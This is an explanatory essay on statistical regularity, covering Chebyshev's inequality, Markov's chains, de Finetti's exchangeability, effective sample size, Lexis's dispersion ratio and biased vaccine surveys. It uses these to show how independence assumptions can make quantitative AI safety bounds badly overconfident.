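# When Large Populations Are Predictable: Independence, Correlation and Safety Bounds

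## Why can a crowd be predicted when its members cannot?

Statistical regularity is the tendency of a total or average over many people to stay nearly constant even though each person's behaviour is unpredictable. Insurers rely on it to set reserves, and engineers rely on it to decide how much load a network must carry. The mathematical explanation is about three centuries old. It holds only under certain conditions, mainly independence, which means that knowing what some people do doesn't help a forecaster predict what others will do. When people copy one another or all react to the same news, the total (the "aggregate") can be nearly as hard to forecast as one person's behaviour.

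The subject matters for AI safety because some researchers want to prove, before an AI system is deployed, limits on the harm it can do. If the system interacts with a large population, the proof has to include a model of how that population behaves, and the easiest model to calculate with is one in which people act independently of one another.

Births are an old example. Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, recounts how the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev used a French record of 215,599 newborns, of whom 110,312 were boys. No parent could have known a child's sex in advance, but from the count alone Chebyshev calculated, in 1845, a probability of 0.99997 that the underlying chance of a boy was between 50.7% and 51.6%. The theorem behind such calculations goes back to Jacob Bernoulli, whose proof appeared in 1713, and Siméon Denis Poisson named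 it the law of large numbers in 1837. Bernoulli believed in predestination and did not think that anything was truly random, but the theorem still holds, because the arithmetic is the same whether a probability represents real chance in a choice or the forecaster's ignorance about it.

### One person's choice as a number

Suppose an AI system runs a service that can handle 10,600 calls a day. One million people might use it, and each has a 1% chance of calling on a given day.

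For any one of these people, let X be 1 if the person calls today and 0 if not. X is a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on chance. Its mean, or expected value, is the sum of each possible value times its probability: 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.99 = 0.01. The mean is a poor forecast for one person, who either calls or doesn't, and the variance measures how poor. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For a yes-or-no variable with probability p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 here. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in calls rather than squared calls and is about 0.0995. The typical error in the forecast for a single person is therefore about ten times the mean.

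The covariance of X and a second person's variable, Y, is the average of the product of their deviations, (X − mean of X) × (Y − mean of Y). It is positive when the two tend to be above their means together. For yes-or-no choices, it equals the probability that both people call minus the probability that both would call if they were independent. If they were independent, both would call with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or on one day in ten thousand. If both actually call on one day in a thousand, the covariance is 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009.

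Covariances are hard to compare because they depend on the units, so statisticians divide them by the two standard deviations. The result is the correlation, ρ, which always lies between −1 and 1. For the pair above it is 0.0009 / 0.0099, or about 0.09, even though the two people call together ten times as often as they would if they were independent. When a behaviour is rare, two people can be strongly connected even if their correlation looks negligible.

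Independent variables always have zero covariance, but variables with zero covariance can still be dependent. *Covariance and Correlation*, Orloff and Bloom's notes for a statistics course at MIT, gives the example of a number drawn with equal probability from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, together with its square. The number determines its square, yet their covariance is zero, because correlation detects only the part of a relationship that follows a straight line. For two yes-or-no choices, zero covariance does imply independence, since it means that both people call exactly as often as they would if their choices were independent.

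### Why the total is steadier than its parts

The key step is the variance of a sum. The deviation of X + Y from its mean is the deviation of X plus the deviation of Y. Square that and there are three terms: the square of the first deviation, the square of the second, and twice their product. Take averages, and

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y).

The same expansion works for n people. If S is the total number of calls, then

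Var(S) = (the sum of the n variances) + 2 × (the sum of the covariances over all pairs).

A million people have a million variances and about 500 billion pairwise covariances. If the people are independent, every covariance is zero and only the variances are left. Each person contributes p(1 − p), so Var(S) = np(1 − p), and the standard deviation of the total is √n × √(p(1 − p)). The expected total is np. The crowd is predictable because its expected total grows in proportion to n, while the spread grows only in proportion to √n.

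| People | Expected calls | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of expected calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0995 | 995% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.995 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.95 | 9.95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.5 | 0.995% |

Individual errors only partly cancel out in a large group. As the group grows, the uncertainty about the number of calls rises, from about 10 calls with ten thousand people to about 100 with a million, but it shrinks as a fraction of the total.

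Covariances can greatly increase the variance of a sum. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Deviation from the Mean* (2015), a textbook chapter, shows that adding a variable to an exact copy of itself multiplies the variance by four, whereas adding two independent variables with the same variance only doubles it. With a million copies, the factor is a million squared. If everyone in the service example did whatever one person did, the expected number of calls would still be 10,000, but the standard deviation would be 99,500. Nobody would call on 99 days out of 100, and a million people would call on the remaining day.

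### The law of large numbers in a few lines

A small variance ought to mean that large deviations are rare. Chebyshev's inequality makes this exact. For any quantity Y with a finite variance, and any distance a,

P(Y is at least a away from its mean) ≤ Var(Y) / a².

The proof starts from the definition of variance as the average squared distance from the mean. Every outcome at least a away from the mean has a squared distance of at least a², so together these outcomes contribute at least a² times their probability to the variance. The other outcomes contribute zero or more. The variance is therefore at least a² times the probability, and dividing by a² gives the inequality. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé published this argument in 1853, and Chebyshev reached the inequality again in 1867. Seneta notes that Chebyshev later credited Bienaymé's method.

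Apply it to the average S/n, the share of people who call. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so under independence the variance of the average is p(1 − p)/n. Hence

P(the share is at least a away from p) ≤ p(1 − p) / (na²).

The right-hand side goes to zero as n grows, however small a is, which is the weak law of large numbers. In the service example, the probability that the share of callers differs from 1% by at least a tenth of a percentage point is at most about 1%. With a hundred million people, this bound would be about 0.01%.

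This proof needs a finite variance, but a longer one by Aleksandr Khinchin needs only a finite mean. Some distributions have neither, and Orloff and Bloom's *Appendix* (2022) to the MIT course notes states that the law may fail for these. Yes-or-no choices always have a finite mean and variance, but amounts of money, or calls per customer when there is no limit on them, may not. The first proof used independence only to make the covariances zero, so a weaker condition would have been enough.

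### Six standard deviations

Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability of a large deviation from the mean, while the central limit theorem gives the approximate shape of the whole distribution. The theorem applies to the total of n independent random variables with the same distribution and a finite variance. When the mean of the total is subtracted from it and the result is divided by the total's standard deviation, its distribution approaches the standard normal distribution, or bell curve, as n grows. This holds whatever the distribution of the individual variables. About 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three.

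Coin flips show how this combines with the square-root rule. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem and the Law of Large Numbers*, compare the chance of more than 55 heads in 100 flips with the chance of more than 220 in 400. Both thresholds are 55% heads, but 55 is one standard deviation above the mean of 50 and 220 is two above the mean of 200, so the probabilities are roughly 16% and 2.5%.

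For the service, the mean is 10,000 calls a day and the standard deviation is about 99.5, so on 95% of days the number of calls falls between roughly 9,805 and 10,195. A capacity of 10,600 is only 6% above the mean, but that is six standard deviations. The normal approximation gives a probability of overload of about 0.8 in a billion per day. The approximation is least reliable this far from the centre, but summing the exact probabilities gives about 1.1 in a billion, or one overloaded day in some 2.5 million years.

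That probability is so small mainly because of the assumptions. Someone who knew only that the mean is 10,000 and that the number of calls cannot be negative could prove only that the probability of overload is at most 94%. (This is Markov's inequality: the probability of reaching a level is at most the mean divided by the level.) If they also knew the variance, Chebyshev's inequality would lower the limit to about 2.7%, or one day in 36. Getting from there to one in a billion requires assuming that all one million people call independently, whether one sums exact probabilities or uses inequalities sharper than Chebyshev's.

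### A figure that looks like a safety bound

A tail bound is a proved upper limit on the probability that an aggregate exceeds a given level. When somebody relies on it as a guarantee, it is a safety bound. An example is "Overload has a probability of at most two in a billion per day", which looks like the standards engineers use for the worst accidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts that at a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour.

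*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee of this kind, built from three components. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A verifier produces a proof, or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, relative to that world model. In the service example, the specification is "no more than 10,600 calls a day", the world model is a million independent people who each have a 1% chance of calling, and the verification is the sum of binomial probabilities.

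Such guarantees remain hard to get for the most capable systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compared the goal with standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, and concluded that methods at the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Researchers have since worked on narrower claims. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives formal bounds on the probability that a language model produces harmful output under a fixed prompt. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a certificate, issued before deployment, that the probability of failure stays below a chosen limit, but only for inputs within a stated domain.

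According to the FAA's aviation guidance, a quantitative analysis alone is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable. Applicants should also justify the assumptions behind the analysis and consider whether several failures could have a common cause. The arithmetic in the service example is correct, so its guarantee can be challenged only on its three assumptions.

**The chance is known and stays at 1%.** It need not be the same for everyone. Poisson extended the law to unequal chances, which make the variance of the total slightly smaller for a given average. But the average must be accurate. If it is really 1.03%, overload happens about once every two years, more than a million times as often as calculated. At 1.06%, the service is overloaded on about half of all days. A large sample does not protect against this kind of error. Orloff and Bloom remark that averaging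 many readings from a badly calibrated instrument gives a highly accurate estimate of the wrong thing. People may also change their habits because of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which would undo a safety record built up earlier. An event that raises everyone's chance on the same day violates both this assumption and the next, and is covered in the section on common events.

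**People decide independently.** This assumption sets 500 billion covariances to zero, and nobody has measured them. Most of the later sections test it. They first cover how much independence the law of large numbers needs and how much damage a small correlation does, then imitation and people who all rely on similar AI models.

**Each person calls at most once**, so no caller can account for more than one ten-thousandth of the expected total. Without that limit, a single customer whose software places 600 calls in a day would use up the entire margin. A later section covers totals that come mostly from a few people or firms.

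## Do people have to act independently for averages to settle?

People do not have to act independently for averages to settle, and the proof came out of a Russian argument about free will. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet had collected figures on marriages, crimes and suicides and found that the yearly rates barely changed. He published his study in 1835 as a "social physics". Marrying and stealing look like personal decisions, so the steady totals were puzzling, and *Statistical Regularity and Free Will* (Seneta, 2003) describes an intense discussion of their causes in western Europe. If a statistician can predict how many people will kill themselves next year, something other than their own choices may seem to fix the number.

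Pavel Nekrasov, a Moscow mathematician who had begun his schooling at a theological seminary, turned this argument round in 1902. Hayes (2013), in *First Links in the Markov Chain*, reconstructs his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Voluntary acts are like the independent events of probability theory, with no causal links between them.
2. The law of large numbers applies only to independent events.
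3. Crime figures and similar social data obey the law of large numbers.
4. So the acts behind the figures are independent and voluntary.

The conclusion would not follow even if the first three steps were true. Step 1 is that free will leads to independence, but reaching the conclusion requires inferring free will from independence. Rolls of a die are also independent, and dice have no free will. Mathematicians could test only the second step.

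As Seneta explains in his history of the law, Nekrasov had noticed that Chebyshev's proof needs only zero covariances, so it is enough for any two of the quantities to be independent. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, although any two of them determine the third. Seneta counts Nekrasov's observation as an important advance. But Nekrasov added that the theorem attains its "full force" under pairwise independence, and Seneta has little doubt from the context that he meant the condition to be necessary. Andrei Markov, a St Petersburg mathematician and a student of Chebyshev, read him the same way. In a 1912 rebuke, translated in Nekrasov's *Theory of Probability* (2004), Markov wrote that the mistake appeared throughout Nekrasov's 1902 work and that one purpose of his own 1906 paper had been to correct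 it.

### Markov's chains

Markov's 1906 paper, which appears in English in Sheynin's *Probability and Statistics Russian papers* (2004), starts from the fact that Chebyshev's argument only needs the variance of the total to grow more slowly than n². Independence is one way to meet this condition, and Markov looked for others.

He began with quantities for which a high value of one lowers the expected values of the rest. Their covariances are negative, so their total varies less than it would under independence. Suppose the service from the previous section handed out exactly 10,000 permits a day at random, and every holder called once. Each of the million people would still have a 1% chance of calling. Their calls would be dependent, since a permit given to one person is unavailable to everyone else, but the total would be 10,000 every day.

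His second case, which mathematicians now call a Markov chain, became famous. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. Hayes gives a toy example in which the chance of rain tomorrow is 10% after a sunny day and 50% after a cloudy or rainy one. Each day's weather depends on the day before, but this dependence fades over time, so the chance of rain a week ahead is about 32% whatever the weather is today.

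For a chain with two states the whole calculation is short. Imagine the million people standing in a line, each of whom sees only whether the person in front has called. Let a be the chance that someone calls if the person in front did, and b the chance if the person in front did not. The difference λ = a − b is then the correlation between neighbours. Each further step along the line multiplies it by λ again, so people k places apart have a correlation of λᵏ. If a and b are both strictly between 0 and 1, λ lies strictly between −1 and 1, and the correlations shrink geometrically. Added up over everyone further down the line, they come to λ/(1 − λ) per person, however long the line is. For a long line, therefore,

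Var(S) ≈ np(1 − p) × (1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

This grows in proportion to n, as it does under independence, and Chebyshev's inequality does the rest.

The share of callers still settles on 1% when the dependence is strong. If a is 50.5% and b is 0.5%, the average chance of calling is still 1%, but a person behind a caller is about a hundred times as likely to call as a person behind a non-caller. Here λ is 0.5, so the variance triples and the standard deviation of the daily total rises from 99.5 calls to about 172. This reduces the safety margin, because a capacity of 10,600 is now three and a half standard deviations above the mean instead of six.

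Markov proved the law of large numbers for chains with any finite number of states, provided every transition has a positive probability. He ended the paper by remarking that "independence of quantities does not constitute a necessary condition" for the law.

Seven years later he applied the theory to the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. By Hayes's account, he counted 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants, with 1,104 places where one vowel followed another, compared with about 3,731 expected if the letters were independent. From these counts, the next letter is a vowel about 13% of the time after a vowel and about 66% of the time after a consonant, which gives λ ≈ −0.54. By the formula above, the variance of the vowel count is then about 30% of its value under independence. Markov did find much less variation than independence would predict, as Link reports in *Traces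 of the Mouth*. The strong dependence between Pushkin's letters makes the share of vowels settle faster than it would if they were independent.

Markov's 1906 proof refuted the claim that averages settle only when events are independent. His letter counts illustrate the result, but no finite text can prove or refute a theorem about limits. Because averages can settle without independence, we cannot infer from steady crime figures that criminals act independently of one another. Markov did not show that criminals influence one another, nor did he settle whether people have free will. Hayes writes that the work forced Nekrasov to give up the claim that the law implies free will.

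### The exact condition

For yes-or-no choices, the average settles on its expected value if and only if the average covariance over all pairs of people tends to zero as the population grows. Markov said in 1906 that he was not looking for a condition that was both necessary and sufficient, as this one is.

Call that average covariance c. Dividing the variance of the total by n² gives

Var(S/n) = (average variance of one person's choice)/n + (1 − 1/n) × c.

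A yes-or-no choice has a variance of at most 1/4, so the first term is at most 1/(4n). This term approaches zero as the population grows, and any variance that remains comes from c.

One direction again follows from Chebyshev's inequality. If c tends to zero, so does Var(S/n), and so does the probability of missing the expected share by any fixed distance. Markov stated this direction in his 1913 textbook for any quantities with finite variances.

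The other direction uses the fact that a share can never be wrong by more than 1. Let q be the probability that the share misses its expected value by more than a. When it does, the squared error is at most 1, and otherwise it is at most a². Hence

Var(S/n) ≤ a² + q.

If the average settles, q tends to zero for every a, however small, so the variance must tend to zero, and so must c. For example, suppose a share stays within one percentage point of its expected value on 9,999 days out of 10,000. Its variance is then at most 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002, and in a large population c cannot be noticeably higher than that.

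This second half fails for quantities without an upper limit, because a very rare and very large error can keep the variance high even while the average settles. In his rebuke, Markov also gave an example of independent quantities whose average never settles. The kth quantity is +√k or −√k with equal probability, so its variance is k. The variance of the total is 1 + 2 + … + n, or about n²/2, so the variance of the average approaches 1/2 instead of zero. Independence is therefore not necessary for averages to settle, and it is not sufficient without some limit on the size of the individual quantities.

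Quetelet's tables therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one Nekrasov wanted. If a rate in a large population stays close to its expected value year after year, the average covariance between members must be small. Many pairs may still be strongly correlated, and the tables don't show why the average is small. Seneta notes that Markov regarded the law of large numbers as a theorem that reflects the regularity of statistics without explaining it.

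### Dependence that fades

What matters, then, is how many of the 500 billion pairs are tied together, and how tightly.

If the million people form 500,000 couples, and the partners in each couple always make the same choice, the correlation within a couple is 1, the highest possible. But only 500,000 pairs are correlated, one in a million of all possible pairs, and the standard deviation of the daily total rises only from 99.5 calls to 141. If each person's choice is instead tied to those of at most 100 others, at most 50 million pairs have nonzero covariance, or one in ten thousand. That fraction goes to zero as the population grows, provided the limit of 100 stays fixed.

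Chains are a little different, because every pair in the line has some correlation, but nearly all pairs are so far apart that it is negligible. This is called mixing. To define it, let α(k) describe two events, one that depends only on the choices up to some point in a sequence and one that depends only on the choices at least k steps later. α(k) is the largest possible gap, over all such events, between the probability that both happen and the product of their separate probabilities. The sequence is strongly mixing if α(k) tends to zero as k grows. "This person calls" and "the person k places further on calls" are two such events, and the gap for them is their covariance, so no covariance at distance k can be larger than α(k). Since most pairs in a long sequence are far apart, the average covariance tends to zero and the average settles.

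All of this requires a measure of distance by which most people are far apart. Days in a sequence meet this condition, and so do villages along a road. It is less clear whether people in a social network do, because a few links may connect almost anyone to almost anyone else. Even if influence weakens with every link, it may not weaken enough for averages to settle.

Markov's condition on the probabilities also excludes the case where a is 100% and b is 0%. Everyone in the line of callers would then copy the first person, so the share of callers would be either 0% or 100%. That share would stay the same all along the line, but nobody could have predicted it before the first person chose.

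### Dependence that everyone shares

Exchangeability is an assumption that doesn't involve distance between people. Their choices are exchangeable if swapping their names changes none of the probabilities. For example, the chance that Anna and Boris call and Clara does not is the same as the chance that Boris and Clara call and Anna does not. The probability of a particular set of people calling depends only on how many are in the set. Exchangeability is a natural assumption for a forecaster who has no information that distinguishes one person from another. It is much weaker than independence because it allows any amount of correlation, as long as every pair has the same amount.

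In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what such a population must look like. For an endless sequence of exchangeable yes-or-no choices, there is a random number θ between 0 and 1 such that, once θ is fixed, the choices are independent and each is a "yes" with probability θ. The probability of s callers among the first n people is then

P(S = s) = (number of ways to choose s people out of n) × E[θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ],

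where E stands for the average over the possible values of θ. Given θ, the ordinary law of large numbers applies, so the share of callers settles on θ. The average settles, in other words, but on a value that is itself random.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence or, in practice, a group small compared with the population it comes from. The lottery for 10,000 permits shows why. Its million participants are exchangeable, but their outcomes are slightly negatively correlated, and a shared θ cannot produce negative correlation.

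The correlation that θ does produce takes three lines to work out. Let p be the mean of θ, so that p is each person's overall chance of calling. Given θ, two people both call with probability θ², so

P(both call) = E[θ²],

Cov(X, Y) = E[θ²] − p² = Var(θ),

and, because each person's choice has variance p(1 − p),

ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)).

If θ never varies, ρ is zero and the choices are independent. If θ is always either 0 or 1, its variance is p(1 − p), ρ is 1, and everyone makes the same choice. Between these extremes, the average covariance equals Var(θ) at every population size, so it does not tend to zero and the share of callers does not settle on p.

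The mathematics is the same whether θ is a real influence that reaches everyone at once, such as a news story, or a fixed rate that the forecaster doesn't know. The difference matters in practice because a forecaster can learn a fixed rate by watching the population for a while. If θ changes, what the forecaster learned about the old value may not apply to the new one.

### A steady year, and then another

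Suppose θ for the service takes a new value each January, either 0.9% or 1.1% with equal probability, and keeps it all year. Within the year, people call independently of one another and from day to day. The mean of θ is still 1%. Its variance is 0.001² = 0.000001, so ρ = 0.000001/0.0099, or about 0.0001.

In a low year the service expects 9,000 calls a day, with a standard deviation of about 94, and is practically never overloaded. In a high year it expects 11,000 calls a day, with a standard deviation of about 104, and is overloaded nearly every day. Before the year starts, a forecast of which kind it will be is no better than a coin toss. After one day's count, the service can tell which kind of year it is, and its forecasts for the remaining days are excellent.

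A larger population does not help with that. The table compares the standard deviation of the daily total, as a share of expected calls, in this case and the earlier ones.

| How people's choices are related | 1 million people | 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.995% | 0.0995% |
| Couples who always choose alike | 1.41% | 0.141% |
| A line, each influenced by the person in front (λ = 0.5) | 1.72% | 0.172% |
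| A shared chance of 0.9% or 1.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

In the first three rows, multiplying the number of people by 100 divides the relative error by 10. In the last row, the error stays the same, even though the correlation between any two people is only 0.0001.

An analyst would have to compare years to find the correlation. Within a year θ is constant and people call independently, so tests on a single year of records would show no dependence between customers. Each year supplies only one value of θ, so twenty years of records would hold over seven billion observations of whether someone called on a given day, but only twenty observations of θ.

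Bienaymé had described this arrangement in 1839, long before de Finetti. Seneta explains that Bienaymé imagined several possible causes, each with its own probability of success, with one cause persisting through a whole set of trials. If the cause is instead chosen afresh for each trial, the scheme reduces to Bernoulli's and the trials are independent. The two versions have the same average chance of success and differ only in how long each cause lasts. Later statisticians, including Wilhelm Lexis, built on such schemes to test whether yearly figures vary more than independent choices would allow. Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, another of these statisticians, complained in 1903 that Nekrasov seemed not to know what statisticians had done since Quetelet.

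## How much predictability does a small correlation remove?

If two of the service's customers have a correlation of 0.0001, both call on about one day in 9,900, instead of one in 10,000. In records of this pair alone, the difference would take roughly 270,000 years to reach one standard error. Yet correlation of about this size, which arises if every customer's chance of calling is 0.9% on some days and 1.1% on others, makes the standard deviation of the daily total ten times as large as it would be if customers called independently.

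### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures this loss as the number of independent people whose average would vary as much as the average of the actual, correlated people.

Suppose that each of n people's choices has variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ, so that every covariance is ρσ². The earlier formula for the variance of an average then becomes

Var(S/n) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

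The average of m independent people has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If some pairs have a higher correlation than others, the formula still works with ρ as the average over all pairs, provided everyone's choice has the same variance.

When ρ is positive, m rises with the population but never reaches 1/ρ, and it is already about half of 1/ρ in a population of 1/ρ people. For a correlation of 0.0001, the limit is 10,000. Ten thousand people are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones, a million to 9,901, and the world's eight billion to just under 10,000.

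| Average correlation ρ | Standard deviation of daily calls | Effective sample size | Ceiling, 1/ρ | Capacity, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5 | 1,000,000 | none | 6.0 |
| 0.000001 | 141 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.3 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 9,901 | 10,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 9,950 | 100 | 100 | 0.06 |

At a correlation of 0.01, the number of calls from the million customers is as hard to forecast, relative to its expected value, as the number from 100 independent customers. For the capacity of 10,600 to be at least five standard deviations above the mean, the average correlation would have to be below about 0.00000045. Even then, the standard deviation may not fully describe the risk, because the total may no longer follow a bell curve, and ρ can be small even when a rare disaster is possible, as the section on common events explains.

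Negative correlation has a much narrower range. The variance of a total cannot fall below zero, so the average correlation among n people cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is about minus one in a million here. The lottery for exactly 10,000 permits reaches this limit, yet nobody could detect the correlation between any two people.

### Chains and clusters

The second row of the table matches the couples who always choose alike, but only for a population of one million. With 100 million people in couples, the average correlation falls to 0.00000001 and the effective sample size rises to 50 million. If the correlation between every pair of people stayed at 0.000001 instead, the effective sample size would be just under one million.

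Markov's chains have no ceiling either. For a line in which neighbours have a correlation of λ, the effective sample size is about

n × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0.5, each person counts as a third of an independent person, however long the line is. For the letters of *Eugene Onegin*, λ is about −0.54, so each letter counts as more than one independent letter, and Markov's 20,000 letters estimate the share of vowels about as precisely as 66,000 independent letters would.

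Many populations fall into clusters, such as villages, schools or offices, whose members resemble one another. Suppose people in the same cluster have a correlation of ρc, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, and people in different clusters have none. In a cluster of k people, each person has only k − 1 correlated partners, so the variance of the total is

1 + (k − 1)ρc

times its value under independence. The survey statistician Leslie Kish named this kind of ratio the design effect. Heagerty and DeLong, in *Intraclass Correlation*, describe the two extremes for clinical trials. At an intraclass correlation of 1, a whole cluster contributes a single data point, and at 0 every participant counts in full. They also describe a trial in which healthcare providers shared staff and facilities, so the researchers had to assign whole clinics to each treatment, and then had to recruit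 more clinics. Extra patients at the same clinics would have added much less.

The table compares effective sample sizes for a correlation of 0.0001 between all pairs, for chains, and for clusters with an intraclass correlation of 0.05. The clusters are either villages of fixed size, which become more numerous as the population grows, or a fixed number of cities, which become larger.

| How people's choices are related | 1 million people | 100 million people |
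|---|---|---|
| Every pair, ρ = 0.0001 | 9,901 | 9,999 |
| Line, λ = 0.5 | 333,000 | 33 million |
| Line, λ = 0.99 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Villages of 100 people | 168,000 | 17 million |
| 100 cities | 1,996 | 2,000 |

Neighbours in the second line are nearly identical, so at a population of one million, the line is equivalent to fewer independent people than a group with a tiny correlation shared by everyone. At 100 million, it is equivalent to more. The cities are equivalent to at most 100/0.05 = 2,000 independent people, because growth adds people to existing clusters without adding clusters.

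### Finding the correlation in the totals

A forecaster does not have to measure 500 billion pairs. Their average correlation shows up in how much the total varies from one period to the next. Let Q be the observed variance of the totals divided by np(1 − p), the variance that independent choices would give. Then

ρ ≈ (Q − 1)/(n − 1).

If the service's daily totals have a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 99.5, Q is about 101 and ρ is about 0.0001. A month of totals is enough to detect this correlation, but detecting it from the records of one pair would take millennia.

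Wilhelm Lexis, a German economist and statistician, made this comparison in the 1870s. Bortkiewicz reviewed the work in 1904 (translated in Sheynin 2019, *Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. The Theory of Population and Moral Statistics*). Lexis began with the sex ratio at birth. He took 816 monthly figures from 34 Prussian districts over two years, and with few exceptions they varied about as much as repeated draws of black and white balls from one urn. So did yearly figures for England and France, and the ratio of boys' to girls' deaths up to about the age of five.

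Most other social figures, including population and "moral" statistics such as suicide rates, varied more than independence would allow. The ratio of male to female deaths at later ages often fluctuated many times more. (Bortkiewicz calls this excess variation "subnormal stability", although some later writers call the same series "supernormal".) Lexis found no figures steadier than chance unless a visible rule or authority regulated them. This weakens Nekrasov's argument at a point Markov did not challenge, because the yearly rates that had amazed Quetelet's readers were usually less steady than independent choices would have made them.

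Lexis explained the excess by letting the underlying probability change from one period to the next. The fluctuations then have a random component, which shrinks as the number of people grows, and what Lexis called a physical component, which does not. Large populations therefore look less regular than small ones when each is compared with its own theoretical standard. With ρ = 0.0001, Q is 1.1 for a town of 1,000 people and 101 for a million. Dividing a country's records into small enough districts could make almost any series appear to fit the theory, an effect Bortkiewicz describes.

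How far Q strays from 1 by luck depends on the number of periods, T. Heiss, in *Lexis, Wilhelm*, credits Aleksandr Chuprov with showing in 1922 that Lexis's ratio has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 2/(T − 1) if the chance is constant and people are independent. With 24 monthly figures, the standard deviation is about 0.3, so the town with a ratio of 1.1 would pass the test.

Chuprov asked in the title of a 1922 paper whether normal stability can be demonstrated empirically, and according to Sheynin he came to reject Lexis's test. A ratio near 1 can be misleading. Q depends only on the average correlation, so positive correlations within families and negative ones between competitors can cancel out. Q also does not detect any shared influence that stays constant throughout the records, such as a chance of calling that changes only each January when the records cover a single calendar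 year. A ratio far above 1 is much more informative, because independent people with a constant chance would almost never produce it.

The number of periods also limits how precisely anyone can estimate the correlation. If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of ρ itself, is about

(1 + 1/(nρ)) × √(2/(T − 1)).

A larger population shrinks only the first factor, which cannot fall below 1. For ρ = 0.0001 and 30 periods, the error is about 290% with a thousand people, 27% with a million and 26% with a hundred million. With a million people and 300 periods, it falls to about 8%. The periods must be independent, so if the shared chance changes only once a year, 300 periods take 300 years. If most of the correlation comes from rare events, the formula understates the error.

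### Large surveys that were wrong

Even a very large survey can estimate a population's average poorly if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The data defect correlation measures this difference. Unlike the ρ used so far, which measures whether two people's choices move together, it can be substantial even if everybody decides independently, for example because vaccinated people are more willing to answer questions about vaccines.

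To define it, let R be 1 for each person whose answer the survey records and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be the true value for each person. The data defect correlation, d, is the correlation between R and Y across the whole population of N people. If n people answer, the recorded share is f = n/N. The covariance of R and Y is f times the survey's error, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations and rearranging gives

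error = d × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of Y. A random sample of m people would have a typical error of σ/√m, so the survey is worth a random sample of about

m ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/d².

The accuracy of a sample depends on the share of the population that answers, and the absolute number of answers can be badly misleading. In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 3 million answers from a population of 300 million, with d = 0.005, are about as accurate as 400 random ones. Meng (2018), who introduced d in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, reached the same figure for a large dataset on the 2016 US presidential election, which is 99.98% smaller than the dataset's nominal size.

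Statisticians can rarely check surveys against official counts, but they could for Covid vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys' estimates of how many adults had received a first dose with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
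|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the largest survey's estimate of the vaccination rate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. With N ≈ 250 million adults and 250,000 answers, a correlation of only d ≈ 0.011 is enough to produce an error of 17 percentage points. Random sampling would typically keep d near 1/√N, or 0.00006. By contrast, the Axios-Ipsos survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official rate in 10 of 11 waves.

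Surveys usually give more weight to people from groups that respond too rarely. Unequal weights make an average more variable, and another of Kish's formulas gives the reduced effective sample size as n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For Household Pulse, the design effect is 4.4 to 4.8, so its 75,000 answers count as roughly 16,000, and the margin of error is still under one point. An effective sample size based on variance alone does not reflect bias, such as a 14-point error in one direction.

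Weighting did not remove the bias either. Delphi-Facebook did not weight by education, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. But Household Pulse weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official rate. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with an official benchmark for adults under 60. Twenty-nine differed significantly from it, 24 of them overestimating vaccination, and the median error was 9.8 points.

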